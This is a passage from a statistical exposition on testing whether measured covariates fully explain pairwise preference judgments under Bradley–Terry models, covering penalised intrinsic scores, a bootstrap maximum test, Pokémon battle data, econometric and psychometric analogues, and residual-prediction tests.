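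A test of whether the intrinsic scores are zero can therefore detect only the part of warmth that the covariates do not predict. If the correlation between warmth and length is 0.8, that part has 36% of the variance of warmth, so the typical intrinsic score is 60% as large as it would be if the two were uncorrelated. Adding covariates that predict warmth shrinks the intrinsic scores further, whether or not people care about those covariates.

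The wrong formula also produces intrinsic scores. In the earlier example of a preference for medium length, the best linear weight on length for responses of 100, 300 and 500 words is zero, which leaves intrinsic scores of −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3. A response's intrinsic score therefore always depends on which covariates the formula includes and how it uses them.

This matters when predicting how people would judge an edited response. In their 2022 paper, Fan and colleagues made a similar prediction for Pokémon, some of which can "mega evolve" into a stronger form. They assumed that a Pokémon's intrinsic score stays the same when it evolves and that only its covariates change, namely attack strength, durability and whether it has evolved. They held out 28 evolved forms and predicted their battles using the intrinsic scores of the earlier forms. The total log loss was 752, compared with 875 when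 they reused the earlier form's overall score from a model without covariates. The lower loss shows that updating the covariates helps, but it doesn't show that the intrinsic scores stay the same.

In the warmth example, padding a response changes its intrinsic score. Adding 100 words of padding raises the response's true score by 0.1, but the fitted model predicts a rise of 0.3 if the analyst keeps the old intrinsic score. The padded response is as warm as before but is now less warm than expected for its length, so its intrinsic score has fallen by 0.2.

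The 2022 paper's simulations show a similar problem when the formula is wrong. They give 200 items new covariates and predict the results from the old intrinsic scores. When every pair had been compared 50 times and the linear formula was correct, the typical error in the predicted probabilities was about 0.7 percentage points, calculated from the paper's summed squared errors. When the formula left out strong interactions between covariates, the error was about 5 points. The intrinsic scores had probably absorbed the interactions among the old covariates, which no longer applied. The model without covariates still did worse, with an error of about 7 points.

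### Features found in only one response

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 responses contains a limerick, and people like that response more than its length and errors would suggest. If an analyst adds an indicator for limericks to the covariates, that response's score includes the sum of the limerick effect and its own intrinsic score, and neither term appears in any other response's score. A limerick effect of 1 with an intrinsic score of zero therefore fits exactly as well as no limerick effect with an intrinsic score of 1, so the analyst can't tell from the data whether people liked the limerick or something else about the response.

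The orthogonal restriction settles this by assumption. For the limerick indicator, the sum of α_i x_i is the intrinsic score of that one response, so the restriction sets that score to zero and attributes the whole effect to the limerick. The sparse restriction does not settle it, because both explanations have at most one non-zero intrinsic score. An analyst can therefore make every intrinsic score zero without explaining anything, by looking at the responses that fit badly and adding an indicator for whatever seems unusual about each one.

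If limericks are the only covariate, two responses contain them, and an unrelated quirk adds 1 to the score of one, the orthogonal restriction gives a limerick effect of 0.5. The intrinsic scores are then 0.5 for the response with the quirk and −0.5 for the other. If m responses contain limericks, 1/m of the quirk's effect is counted in the limerick effect and the remaining 1 − 1/m is the intrinsic score of the response with the quirk, which is 0.95 when m = 20.

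The fraction 1/m is the response's leverage, which measures how closely the covariate part of the model can match that response's individual score. The average leverage is (d + 1)/n. Both papers assume that no response's leverage exceeds a fixed multiple of this average, and call this the incoherence condition. A feature found in only one response gives that response a leverage of 1. With 1,000 responses and 12 covariates, the average is 0.013, so the limerick response's leverage would be about 77 times the average. The theorems about estimation errors therefore offer no useful guarantee for datasets with such features.

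To separate the limerick's effect from the rest of the response's appeal, a researcher needs other responses with limericks. Writing a version of the same response without the limerick also helps, but only if removing it leaves the rest of the appeal unchanged. This is the same kind of assumption as the one about Pokémon.

### Unobserved quality in demand estimation

Economists face a similar problem when they estimate demand. A car's appeal depends on measured characteristics, such as its size and price, but also on qualities the economist does not observe, such as styling. Berry (1994), in *Estimating Discrete-Choice Models of Product Differentiation*, allows prices to be correlated with such unobserved factors. The method infers the average utility of each product from market shares. In the simplest case, described in the online textbook chapter *Chapter 60 Structural Econometrics and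 Demand Estimation*, this average utility is the logarithm of the product's market share minus the logarithm of the share of consumers who buy none of the products.

If 20% of households buy car A, 10% buy car B and 50% buy no car, the utilities are −0.92 and −1.61. The difference of 0.69 is the logarithm of A's 2-to-1 odds against B, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The economist then relates these utilities to the cars' measured characteristics. The part of a car's utility that these characteristics don't explain is its unobserved quality, which corresponds to a response's intrinsic score.

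The two approaches differ in how they treat correlation between the measured and unmeasured parts. Firms can often charge more for a car with attractive styling. An ordinary regression would make unobserved quality uncorrelated with price by construction, as the orthogonal restriction does for intrinsic scores. The estimated effect of price would then include part of the styling's appeal, and buyers would seem less sensitive to price than they are. Economists avoid this bias with instrumental variables, which affect the price but are unrelated to unobserved quality.

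Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995) developed the best-known version of this approach in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*. Petrin, Ponder and Seo point out that it normally assumes that unobserved quality is unrelated, on average, to the products' observed characteristics. This assumption could easily be wrong, since the same firm chooses both, so they develop a method that allows the two to be correlated.

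An instrument for length would have to change a response's length without changing anything else that people care about. Randomly assigning a model to write either 100 or 400 words would probably not qualify, because the longer responses would also explain more. An analyst needs an instrument, or an experiment that changes only the padding, to find out whether padding makes a response more appealing, but not to find out whether the covariates account for people's choices.

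## The maximum test for non-zero intrinsic scores

Even if the covariates fully explain people's preferences, the estimated intrinsic scores will rarely be exactly zero, because choices are partly random. In their 2024 paper, Fan and colleagues estimate every intrinsic score and divide each estimate by its standard error. They reject the full-explanation hypothesis if the largest ratio, ignoring sign, is larger than chance would plausibly produce. This threshold rises with the number of responses. Among 200 responses whose intrinsic scores are all zero, about nine will have ratios above 2 or below −2. If the ratios were independent, the largest, ignoring sign, would exceed 3.66 in 5% of datasets.

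### Fitting the scores with a penalty

Suppose L people judge each pair, and ȳ_ij is the share of them who prefer response i to response j. The loss is

ℓ(α, β) = −Σ [ȳ_ij log σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − ȳ_ij) log σ(s_j − s_i)], where s_i = α_i + β·x_i

This sum is the log loss from earlier, averaged over the L labels of each pair and added up across all the pairs that people compared.

Minimising ℓ alone cannot separate α from β, because many splits of the same total scores fit equally well. Fan and colleagues therefore add two terms and minimise

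ℓ(α, β) + λ Σ |α_i| + (τ/2) (Σ α_i² + Σ β_m²)

The term with λ is an ℓ1 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for every unit of intrinsic score, positive or negative, and nothing for the covariates' weights. If two splits fit equally well, minimising the loss therefore selects the one whose intrinsic scores have the smaller sum of absolute values. In the earlier bullet-list example with ten responses, this sum is 1 under the sparse split and 1.6 under the orthogonal one, so the penalty favours the sparse split.

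The term with τ is a small ridge penalty, which guarantees exactly one minimum. Fan and colleagues don't want it to affect the estimates noticeably, and their theory allows any τ below a certain bound.

They find the minimum by proximal gradient descent. Each iteration moves all the parameters a short distance downhill on the loss without the ℓ1 penalty, then moves every intrinsic score towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.05, a score of 0.12 becomes 0.07 and a score of −0.03 becomes 0, which is how the fit produces scores of exactly zero. The proofs start the algorithm from the true parameters, which nobody knows in practice, only to show that the minimum lies close to them. An analyst can start from zero because the loss is convex and has a single minimum.

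### Why the penalty biases the estimates

For a response i, let g_i be its predicted wins minus its actual wins:

g_i = Σ_j [σ(ŝ_i − ŝ_j) − ȳ_ij]

The sum runs over the responses that people compared with i, and each of them counts as one possible win. If six of ten people prefer i to j, i gets 0.6 of a win. Because g_i is also the slope of ℓ with respect to α_i, a fit without a penalty would adjust α_i until g_i was zero. With the penalty, raising a positive α_i improves the objective only while the actual wins exceed the predicted wins by more than λ, so the estimate stops too close to zero. If the gap is already smaller than λ when α_i is zero, the estimate stays at zero.

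For example, suppose ten people compare a response with each of 40 others, and all the other scores are zero and known. The response wins 60% of the 400 judgments. If each pair's ten judgments count as one comparison, that is 24 wins out of 40, while a score of zero predicts 20. Without a penalty, the estimated intrinsic score is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With λ = 1.5, the fitted score predicts 22.5 wins, a win rate of 56.25%, so the estimate is only 0.25. With λ = 5, the estimate is zero, because the response has only four more wins than a score of zero predicts, which is less than λ.

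### The one-step correction

To remove most of this bias, Fan and colleagues subtract the slope divided by the curvature:

α̃_i = α̂_i − g_i / h_i, where h_i = Σ_j σ(ŝ_i − ŝ_j) (1 − σ(ŝ_i − ŝ_j))

The curvature h_i measures how quickly the slope changes as α_i changes. If the slope is −1.5 and rises by about 10 per unit of α_i, α_i has to rise by about 0.15 for the slope to reach zero. This is one step of Newton's method on the unpenalised loss, with every other parameter fixed at its penalised estimate.

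The standard error of the corrected score is 1/√(L h_i), so its ratio is √(L h_i) α̃_i. In the example, the correction gives nearly the same answer for very different penalties:

| Penalty λ | Penalised score | Slope g | Curvature h | Corrected score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.405 | 0 | 9.60 | 0.405 | 3.97 |
| 1.5 | 0.251 | −1.5 | 9.84 | 0.404 | 4.01 |
| 5 | 0 | −4 | 10.00 | 0.400 | 4.00 |

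Rejecting the hypothesis whenever the uncorrected penalised fit contains a non-zero intrinsic score would make the result depend almost entirely on λ. The theory gives λ only up to an unknown constant, and a low value produces many scores that are non-zero purely by chance.

Another alternative is to keep the responses with non-zero penalised scores, set all other intrinsic scores to zero and refit without the ℓ1 penalty. Fan and colleagues compared this with the one-step correction on 100 simulated datasets of 100 items each. For each of six items, they computed 95% confidence intervals for the differences between its score and all the others. With the one-step correction, the intervals contained the true differences in 95% to 98% of the datasets. With refitting, they did so in 93% or 94% for the three items with non-zero intrinsic scores, but only 88% or 89% for the three with intrinsic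 scores of zero. This is probably because refitting doesn't account for uncertainty about which scores are non-zero. Refitting gave much narrower intervals for the items' ranks, so it may still be useful for ranking, but the correction seems safer for testing.

Fan and colleagues prove that the error in a corrected score, divided by its standard error, approximately follows a standard normal distribution when the dataset is large enough. They also checked this by simulation, with 200 items and five non-zero intrinsic scores between 0.3 and 0.48 in size. They ran 500 simulations for each of two dataset sizes and two penalties per size, then plotted the errors for one item and one covariate weight. The plots closely followed the normal curve. But the test depends on the extreme tails, and 500 simulations are too few to check the approximation there, because a standard normal variable falls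 outside ±3.66 only about once in 4,000 draws.

### The largest ratio

The test statistic is the largest ratio, ignoring sign:

T₁ = max_i |√(L h_i) α̃_i|

When the penalised estimate for a response is zero, the corrected score is −g_i/h_i. The ratio is then the number of judgments the response won minus the number the model predicted, divided by the standard deviation of the number won. In the example with λ = 5, the response won 240 judgments and the model predicted 200. The standard deviation is √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10, so the ratio is 4.

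Fan and colleagues prove that if λ is as large as their theory requires, the penalised fit almost never gives a non-zero score to a response whose true intrinsic score is zero. So if the covariates fully explain preferences, all the penalised scores will be zero in nearly every dataset. The test then consists of fitting a model with only the covariates and finding the response whose wins differ most from the model's predictions, relative to chance variation.

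The test cannot detect an intrinsic score that a covariate's weight can reproduce. Fitting the weights makes Σ g_i x_i zero for each covariate, apart from the small effect of the ridge term. If only one response contains a limerick, the sum for the limerick indicator is just that response's g_i, so its predicted wins must equal its actual wins. Its penalised score is zero because the penalty applies to the intrinsic score but not to the limerick weight, so its corrected score is zero too. The response therefore contributes nothing to T₁, even if it is the most popular in the dataset.

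An analyst looking for a missing covariate can start with the response that has the largest ratio, but that response isn't always the exceptional one. With a high penalty, the weights can absorb part of an exceptional response's appeal and make ordinary responses with the same feature seem unpopular, as the orthogonal split did in the bullet-list example. The evidence against the hypothesis is still sound in such a case, but it may be wrong to attribute it to a particular response.

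### The threshold from the multiplier bootstrap

The ratios are not independent, because every judgment adds a win to one response and a loss to another. The correlation between any two ratios depends on the comparison graph. Fan and colleagues therefore estimate the threshold from the data with a Gaussian multiplier bootstrap.

After the fit, each judgment has a residual, which is the predicted probability that response i wins minus the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). The bootstrap multiplies every residual by its own random number from a standard normal distribution, adds up the products for each response, and records the largest standardised total:

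G = max_i |Σ_j Σ_l r_ij^(l) ω_ij^(l)| / √(L h_i)

Here r_ij^(l) is the residual of the l-th judgment of the pair, and ω_ij^(l) is its random multiplier. Recomputing G many times with new multipliers shows how large the maximum tends to be by chance. The threshold for a test of size 5% is the 95th percentile of these values.

The multipliers remove the systematic part of the residuals and keep the random part. In the example with λ = 5, each of the response's 240 wins has a residual of −0.5 and each of its 160 losses has a residual of 0.5, so the residuals add up to −40, four standard deviations from zero. After multiplication, the total has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.25) = 10, as chance alone would produce if the response had no intrinsic score. Because both responses in a judgment share the same multiplier, the procedure also reproduces the correlations between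 the ratios.

The whole test, with B bootstrap draws, is as follows:

```
fit α̂ and β̂ by minimising the penalised loss
for each response i:
    g[i] = predicted wins − actual wins
    h[i] = Σ over opponents j of P(i beats j) × P(j beats i)
    ratio[i] = sqrt(L × h[i]) × (α̂[i] − g[i] / h[i])
T1 = largest |ratio[i]|

repeat B times:
    draw a standard normal multiplier for every judgment
    for each response i:
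        total[i] = Σ of residual × multiplier over i's judgments
    record G = largest |total[i]| / sqrt(L × h[i])

threshold = 95th percentile of the recorded G values
reject the full-explanation hypothesis if T1 > threshold
```

The bootstrap never refits the model, so it takes little compute even for large datasets. Fan and colleagues used 200 draws in their experiments, which leaves some noise in the threshold. For any one dataset, the true chance of exceeding the threshold would typically differ from 5% by about 1.5 percentage points. Several thousand draws would make this error negligible.

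### Assumptions

The theory assumes that each possible pair of responses enters the comparison graph independently with probability p, so each response has about np opponents. Each pair in the graph then receives L independent labels. L can be 1 as long as each response has many opponents, so the theory does not require repeated labels.

The test gives each response one fixed set of covariates, whereas *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* lets them change from one comparison to the next. An analyst who wanted to allow for screen position would therefore have to extend the test. The covariates must also satisfy two related conditions. The incoherence condition limits each response's leverage, and the other keeps the comparisons informative about every pattern of intrinsic scores that the covariates cannot reproduce. At most k of the intrinsic scores may be non-zero, with k within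 the limits needed for identification.

The remaining conditions concern the amount of data. Let κ be the odds that the response with the highest total score beats the one with the lowest. If it would win 90% of the time, for instance, κ is 9. For some constant C that the paper does not specify, the theory requires

npL ≥ C κ⁶ (k + d)³ (d + 1) log n

np ≥ C κ² (k + d)

n ≥ C κ² (k + d)(d + 1)

The sixth power makes the first condition very demanding when some responses are much better than others. κ⁶ is 64 when κ = 2, but 531,441 when κ = 9.

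Each response needs many opponents because the test treats its wins as approximately normal. Suppose a response has only one opponent and one label, and the covariates give it a 5% chance of winning. If it wins, its ratio is √(0.95/0.05), or about 4.4, well above the 3.66 threshold for 200 independent normal ratios. This would happen 5% of the time, whereas a normal variable would almost never be that large.

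### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 4.1 in the paper limits how far the test's size can be from its target. If the full-explanation hypothesis is true and c is the bootstrap threshold for a 5% test, then

|P(T₁ > c) − 0.05| ≤ C [ (log⁵n / np)^(1/4) + (κ³ (d + 1) log n / √(np)) × (κ³ √(log n / L) + √(k + d)) ]

where log⁵n is the fifth power of log n, and C is again an unspecified constant. The term (log⁵n / np)^(1/4) comes from approximating the wins by a normal distribution and the threshold by a bootstrap. The rest comes mainly from estimating the weights and intrinsic scores. If κ, k and d stay fixed and the number of opponents per response grows faster than the fifth power of log n, the whole bound shrinks to zero. The theorem therefore proves that the size approaches 5% as datasets grow in this way.

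The bound doesn't prove that the test's size is close to 5% at any realistic sample size. In the paper's simulation, n = 200 and p = 0.5, so log n is 5.3, np is 100, and the normal approximation term is about 2.5C. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so this term alone makes the bound useless unless C is below about 0.4. The rest of the bound is larger. It is at least 4.1 even if all the responses are equally good (κ = 1) and k is zero, and it rises to 54 if κ is 2.

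If C were 1 and p stayed at 0.5, reducing the normal approximation term to 0.05 would take about 7 trillion responses. Collecting more labels for the same pairs would not help, because L does not appear in that term. The test may still work well, since theorems of this kind often give bounds far above the actual error. But for a dataset of a few hundred responses, evidence that the test's size is right has to come from simulation.

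The paper has no theorem about power. Its result on corrected scores suggests that a non-zero intrinsic score will increase the corresponding ratio, roughly in proportion to √(L h_i). The paper again uses only simulation to show how often this leads to a rejection.

### The simulation

Fan and colleagues simulated 200 items with three covariates, whose combined effect on an item's score was between −0.5 and 0.5. They gave five items positive or negative intrinsic scores between 0.03ρ and 0.048ρ in size, set the rest to zero, and varied the signal level ρ from 0 to 5. At ρ = 0, all intrinsic scores were zero, so the full-explanation hypothesis was true. On average, they compared half of all pairs, with 160 labels per compared pair, so a typical dataset had about 1.6 million labels, or nearly 16,000 per item. They generated 100 datasets at each signal level.

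They report that the false rejection rate was well controlled for a 5% test at ρ = 0. Power rose quickly with ρ and reached 1 at ρ = 3, where the non-zero scores were between 0.09 and 0.145 in size. These effects are small. An item with an intrinsic score of 0.09 beats an otherwise identical item 52.2% of the time, and one with a score of 0.145 wins 53.6% of the time. The test can detect them because the large number of labels reduces the standard error to about 0.016, which puts the five scores roughly 5.6 to 9 standard errors from zero. At ρ = 1, the scores would be about two to three standard errors from zero, and each would usually fall short of the threshold.

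One hundred datasets are enough to show that the power at ρ = 3 is high. If the test rejects in all 100, the true power is at least 97%, with 95% confidence. The datasets are less informative about the test's size. A test with a true false rejection rate of 10% would still produce five or fewer false rejections in 100 datasets about 6% of the time. The simulation therefore makes a badly inflated size unlikely, but it can't rule out a size a few percentage points too high.

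The simulation used λ = 0.5, which is low relative to the theory. The theory sets λ to an unspecified constant times κ√((d + 1) np log n / L), which is at least 3.6 here if the constant is 1. With λ = 0.5, about a fifth of the items would receive non-zero penalised scores by chance, even if every true intrinsic score were zero. The test's size still seemed right, presumably because the correction removes most of the penalty's effect.

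The conditions were also very favourable in other ways. Each item had enough labels for the normal approximation to be excellent, the compared pairs were chosen at random, and the linear formula was correct apart from the five intrinsic scores. The paper doesn't check the test's size when there are only a few labels per item, or when the graph is made of many small, separate groups.

### The Pokémon data

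The paper's one test on real data uses a public set of 50,000 battles between 800 Pokémon. As in their 2022 paper, Fan and colleagues held out 28 evolved forms for prediction. They also removed 15 Pokémon that were not connected to the main comparison graph, leaving 757. The three covariates were the logarithms of attack strength and HP (durability), and whether the Pokémon had mega evolved. They ran the test with five penalties:

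| Penalty λ | Non-zero penalised scores | T₁ | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 505 | 11.0 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 277 | 9.6 | 4.4 |
| 30 | 86 | 9.3 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 4 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 0 | 9.5 | 4.6 |

The test rejects the full-explanation hypothesis by a wide margin at every penalty. The theorem's bound is as uninformative here as in the simulation, but only an enormous error in the threshold would change the result. The number of non-zero penalised scores falls from 505 to zero as λ rises, while T₁ hardly changes above λ = 20.

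The test rejects at λ = 50 even though the penalised fit sets every intrinsic score to zero. A penalised score of zero means only that the gap between actual and predicted wins was no larger than λ, and such a gap can still be far larger than chance would produce. If the pairings were random, most pairs that met did so only once, so the penalty is roughly a number of battles. Suppose a Pokémon fights 100 battles, and the covariates give it a 50% chance in each. If it wins 95, it has 45 more wins than predicted, so a penalty of 50 keeps its score at zero. But the standard deviation of its wins is only 5, so the ratio of its excess wins to the standard deviation is 9. At λ = 50, T₁ is the largest ratio of this kind in the model with covariates alone.

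The thresholds are a further sign that the model fits poorly. For 757 independent ratios with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold would be 3.98, and correlations between the ratios could only lower it. Four of the five thresholds are well above that, probably because some of the model's confident predictions were wrong, which made the residuals larger than they would be under a correct model. For instance, if the model predicts an 80% chance of winning and the real chance is 50%, the average squared residual is 0.34 instead of 0.16. A bad model therefore raises both T₁ and the threshold. The higher threshold slightly reduces the test's power, but here T₁ rose far more than the threshold did.

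The results at λ = 10 also suggest that the intrinsic scores are not sparse. A typical Pokémon fought a little over 120 battles, so the standard deviation of its wins was at most about 5.5. If all the intrinsic scores were zero, chance alone would give only around 50 of the 757 Pokémon non-zero penalised scores. In fact, 505 had them, which is also more than the 376 that the identification condition allows for 757 items and three covariates. The sparse model may therefore be a poor description of these data, and the penalised scores may not reveal which Pokémon are unusual. This does not undermine the rejection, because the threshold only has to be right when every intrinsic score is zero.

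The rejection is not surprising, because the model leaves out many of the features that Pokémon games record for each creature. These include defence, special attack, special defence and speed, as well as the creature's one or two types, such as fire or water, which affect how much damage its attacks do to particular opponents. The result therefore shows that attack strength, HP and mega evolution do not account for the outcomes in a linear formula, but it does not show whether a fuller list of measured features would. To learn whether unmeasured qualities are needed, an analyst would have to add the other measured features and run the test again.

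Fan and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in July 2024, and it does not appear to have a later version or a journal publication. Their 2022 paper on the model without sparsity came out in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2024. The preprint does not apply the test to human judgments of AI responses, and its conclusion lists a connection with reinforcement learning from human feedback as a direction for future research.

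## Pooled tests and tests that predict the residuals

The maximum test depends on the single response with the largest ratio. If most responses have small non-zero intrinsic scores, the test may miss them, even though together they would be strong evidence against the full-explanation hypothesis. Pooled tests add up the evidence from every response, but they still need several comparisons per response, which reward modelling datasets rarely provide. Tests that predict the residuals avoid this requirement by looking for unmeasured features that many responses share.

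### A free score for every response

The most direct pooled test fits two Bradley–Terry models to the same choices. One builds every score from the covariates, and the other gives each response its own free score. Cattelan calls these the structured and unstructured models. The free scores can reproduce any scores that the covariates produce, so they always fit at least as well. The likelihood-ratio statistic measures how much better they fit over N judgments:

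Λ = 2N × (log loss of the covariate model − log loss of the free-score model)

If the covariates explain everything and each response has plenty of comparisons, Λ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of extra parameters in the free-score model. With n responses in a connected comparison graph and d covariates, that number is n − 1 − d. If people compare responses only within a prompt, each of the P prompts has its own arbitrary constant, so the number is n − P − d. Λ should be close to its degrees of freedom on average, and a much larger value is evidence that the covariates miss something.

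The baseball data of Turner and Firth allow a simple version of the test with no covariates, where the hypothesis is that all seven teams are equally good. Giving each team its own score reduces twice the total log loss by 34.0, with six degrees of freedom. If the hypothesis were true, a reduction at least this large would occur about seven times in a million. The chi-squared approximation is reliable here because the teams met often, with Milwaukee alone playing 39 home games against the other six.

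The test assumes that free scores can describe the choices. If people judged each pair many times, an analyst can check this assumption by comparing the free-score model with one that gives every pair its own probability. Turner and Firth's data cover citations among four statistics journals, with each citation counted as a win for the cited journal. The four journals form six pairs and need three free scores. The free-score model's deviance is 4.3 higher, with three degrees of freedom and a p-value of 23%, so these data give no reason to doubt the assumption.

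### Why the chi-square threshold fails

The threshold is useless when each response has only one comparison. Suppose a dataset has 12 covariates and 1,000 separate pairs with one label each. Free scores can fit these pairs almost perfectly, so Λ is 2,000 times the covariate model's log loss. With 988 degrees of freedom, the 5% threshold is 1,062.

If annotators choose by tossing coins, the full-explanation hypothesis is true, because nothing in the texts could help predict their choices. Yet the covariate model's log loss is about 0.687, so Λ is about 1,374 and the test rejects practically every time. If the covariates give each favourite a 90% chance and are right on average, the log loss is about 0.325 and Λ is about 650. The test then practically never rejects, even in the earlier example where an unmeasured quality makes the true chances 99% and 81%. The test rejects whenever the log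 loss exceeds 0.53, so it measures how predictable the choices are, not whether a covariate is missing.

A few more comparisons per response may not be enough, because small errors in the chi-square approximation add up across responses. Suppose 1,000 responses are each compared with ten others whose scores are known, and every choice is 50/50. On average, each response adds 1.06 to Λ instead of the 1 that the chi-square distribution assumes. This adds an extra 60 in total, which raises the false rejection rate of a 5% test to about 38%. With 100 comparisons per response, the rate is about 6%.

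Confidence intervals from the free-score model have a similar problem. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* simulates 100 subjects with 30 covariates that vary between comparisons. The 95% intervals for the difference between two scores contained the true difference 94% to 95% of the time when each subject had about 50 opponents, but only 87% to 89% of the time when each had about ten. Fang and colleagues explain that classical theory does not directly apply when the number of parameters grows with the data. That happens here because every new response adds a score.

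An analyst can get a better threshold by simulating many sets of labels from the fitted covariate model, refitting both models to each set, and using the 95th percentile of the resulting Λ values. Cattelan describes the use of simulation for sparse tables of choices, where the usual statistics also do not follow a chi-square distribution. Cattelan also reviews statistics that take less computing, but these require independent repetitions of every comparison.

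Simulation corrects the size of the test but cannot add information. In the coin-tossing example, the simulated values of Λ would also be about 1,374, so the false rejections would stop. In the 90% example, they would be about 650, as in the real data, so the test would still miss the unmeasured quality.

### Intrinsic scores as random draws

Another pooled test replaces the thousands of free scores with a single extra parameter. It treats the intrinsic scores as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²:

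s_i = β·x_i + α_i, where α_i ~ N(0, σ²)

The full-explanation hypothesis is then that σ² = 0. Turner and Firth implemented this model in their R package BradleyTerry2. Their example predicts the winners of fights between Augrabies flat lizards. With body length as the only covariate, the estimated standard deviation σ is 1.13. A fuller model adds head length and two measures of throat colour, and gives separate scores to two lizards whose colour measurements are missing. In this model σ falls only to 1.11, although Turner and Firth describe it as much reduced.

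A σ of 1.11 means that the scores of two lizards with identical measurements typically differ by about 1.57, which would give the stronger lizard an 83% chance of winning. The model also gives larger, more realistic standard errors for the covariates' weights than the original analysis did. The two body measurements are no longer significant at the 5% level, though the two colour measures are. An analyst who ignores intrinsic scores may therefore be too confident both about the effect of a covariate such as length and about having the right list of covariates.

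BradleyTerry2 also prints a test of σ, which divides the estimate by its standard error. The ratios are 4.3 and 3.4, and the package converts them into p-values with the normal distribution. This isn't strictly valid, because σ cannot be negative, so when the true σ is zero, the estimate can only be too high.

The boundary also changes the likelihood-ratio test. If σ² is really zero, the data would fit best with a negative variance about half the time. Since a variance can't be negative, the estimate and the likelihood-ratio statistic are then both exactly zero. Self and Liang (1987), in *Asymptotic Properties of Maximum Likelihood Estimators and Likelihood Ratio Tests Under Nonstandard Conditions*, show that in the simplest cases the statistic is zero half the time and otherwise follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The 5% threshold is therefore 2.71, not the usual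 3.84. Using 3.84 reduces the test's size to 2.5% and lowers its power. The half-and-half split is approximate in a finite dataset, so simulating from the covariate model is safer here too.

The fitting method is also a concern, because BradleyTerry2 uses penalised quasi-likelihood, an approximation that Cattelan says does not perform well with binary data. The lizard ratios are large enough that some unexplained variation seems likely, but the exact p-values are not very reliable.

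### What the variance test adds up

A simpler version of the test needs only the covariate model. For each response, let w_i be the number of judgments it won, e_i the number the covariates predict, and v_i the variance of its wins under that prediction. The statistic is

Q = Σ [(w_i − e_i)² − v_i]

If the weights were known, Q/2 would be the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to σ² at σ² = 0, so a large positive Q means that allowing some unexplained variation would improve the fit. The maximum test uses the same gaps, w_i − e_i, when all the penalised scores are zero. Squaring and adding the gaps lets many modest ones together lead to a rejection, even if none stands out.

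Most of the information in Q comes from responses that appear in several judgments. A response with unmeasured appeal will tend to win more often than the model predicts across its opponents. In the version of the model with normal errors that Cattelan presents, if two comparisons share a response on the same side, their underlying differences in appeal have a correlation of σ²/(1 + 2σ²), which is one third when σ² = 1.

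If each response appears in only one judgment, no such pattern can exist. The same model then gives

P(i beats j) = Φ(β·(x_i − x_j) / √(1 + 2σ²))

where Φ is the normal equivalent of the logistic function σ(z). Random intrinsic scores with σ² = 1 therefore have exactly the same effect as dividing every weight by √3. A weight of 0.60 with unexplained variation gives the same probabilities as a weight of 0.35 without it, so no amount of data can distinguish them. In the logistic model the match is only approximate, but any difference would depend on the exact shape of the curve, which is poor evidence for a missing covariate.

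### The precedent from educational testing

Psychologists have asked the same thing about exam questions for decades. In the Rasch model, a person with ability θ answers question i correctly with probability σ(θ − b_i), where b_i is the question's difficulty. Hamilton and colleagues list the Bradley–Terry model as a conditional form of the Rasch model. If a person gets exactly one of questions i and j right, the probability that it was question i is σ(b_j − b_i). The person's ability cancels out, and the easier question has the higher Bradley–Terry score.

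Fischer (1973), in *The linear logistic test model as an instrument in educational research*, replaced the Rasch model's free difficulties with a weighted sum of the questions' features, such as the differentiation rules needed to solve a calculus problem. A likelihood-ratio test of this model against the Rasch model is used to check whether the features explain all differences in difficulty. With 30 questions and six features, the test has 30 − 1 − 6 = 23 degrees of freedom. The chi-square approximation usually works much better here than for AI responses, because hundreds or thousands of people answer each question.

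In applications, psychologists have generally found that this test rejects Fischer's model, often even when the predicted difficulties correlate strongly with the free ones, though this is not based on a systematic count. Rejection is also to be expected with so many answers. Suppose 1,000 people answer those 30 questions, and the features explain 90% of the variance in difficulty. If the difficulties have a variance of 1, the unexplained parts have a standard deviation of 0.32, while the standard error of each difficulty is only about 0.07. Λ would then be nearly 500, compared with a 5% threshold of 35, so the test would almost certainly reject a model that most researchers would consider excellent.

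One response was to stop requiring a perfect explanation. Janssen, Schepers and Peres (2004), in *Models with Item and Item Group Predictors*, add a random error to each question's difficulty:

b_i = (weighted sum of the features) + ε_i, where ε_i ~ N(0, σ²)

This is the random-effects model again, with questions in place of responses. It is mainly useful for estimating how much the features explain. In the example, σ² would be about 0.1 and the features would explain about 90% of the variance. A test would still reject σ² = 0, but the estimate would show that the rejection matters little. The same could easily happen with preferences, because annotators probably care about something beyond a dozen measured features.

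### Predicting what the covariates miss

If each response appears in only one comparison, an analyst can still look for patterns across different responses. Turner and Firth do this by hand for the lizards. They fit the model with body length alone and combine each lizard's prediction errors into a residual, which estimates how far its predicted score is from its real one. A weighted regression of these residuals on a covariate already in the model always gives a slope of zero. But Turner and Firth's plot shows the residuals rising clearly with a measure of ultraviolet throat colour, which the model omits, so lizards with high values win more often than their body length predicts.

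This method requires someone to think of throat colour and measure it. Shah and Bühlmann (2018), in *Goodness-of-fit tests for high dimensional linear models*, use a prediction algorithm to search for patterns that a linear regression misses. They fit the regression, train a flexible method such as a random forest to predict the residuals, and use a measure of its prediction error as the test statistic. If the regression is correct, the residuals should be unpredictable. But a flexible algorithm will always find some pattern in its training data, so they calibrate the test by simulation. With normal errors and ordinary least squares, this calibration is exact, because the distribution of the scaled residuals doesn't depend on the unknown weights.

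Preference labels lack this property because a label's variance depends on its probability, and therefore on the weights. Janková, Shah and colleagues (2020) extend the approach to logistic regression and related models in *Goodness-of-fit testing in high dimensional generalized linear models*. They learn the pattern on one part of the data and test it on another. They prove that, under certain conditions, the test statistic is approximately standard normal in large samples if the original model is correct. Neither paper applies its test to human judgments of AI responses, but the Bradley–Terry model with covariates is a logistic regression, so the approach can be used there too.

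For preference data, the test could work as follows:

1. Divide the prompts at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Fit the covariate model to the training set and calculate each comparison's residual, which is 1 or 0 for the outcome minus the predicted probability.
3. Train a language model or another flexible model to predict these residuals from the texts of the two responses.
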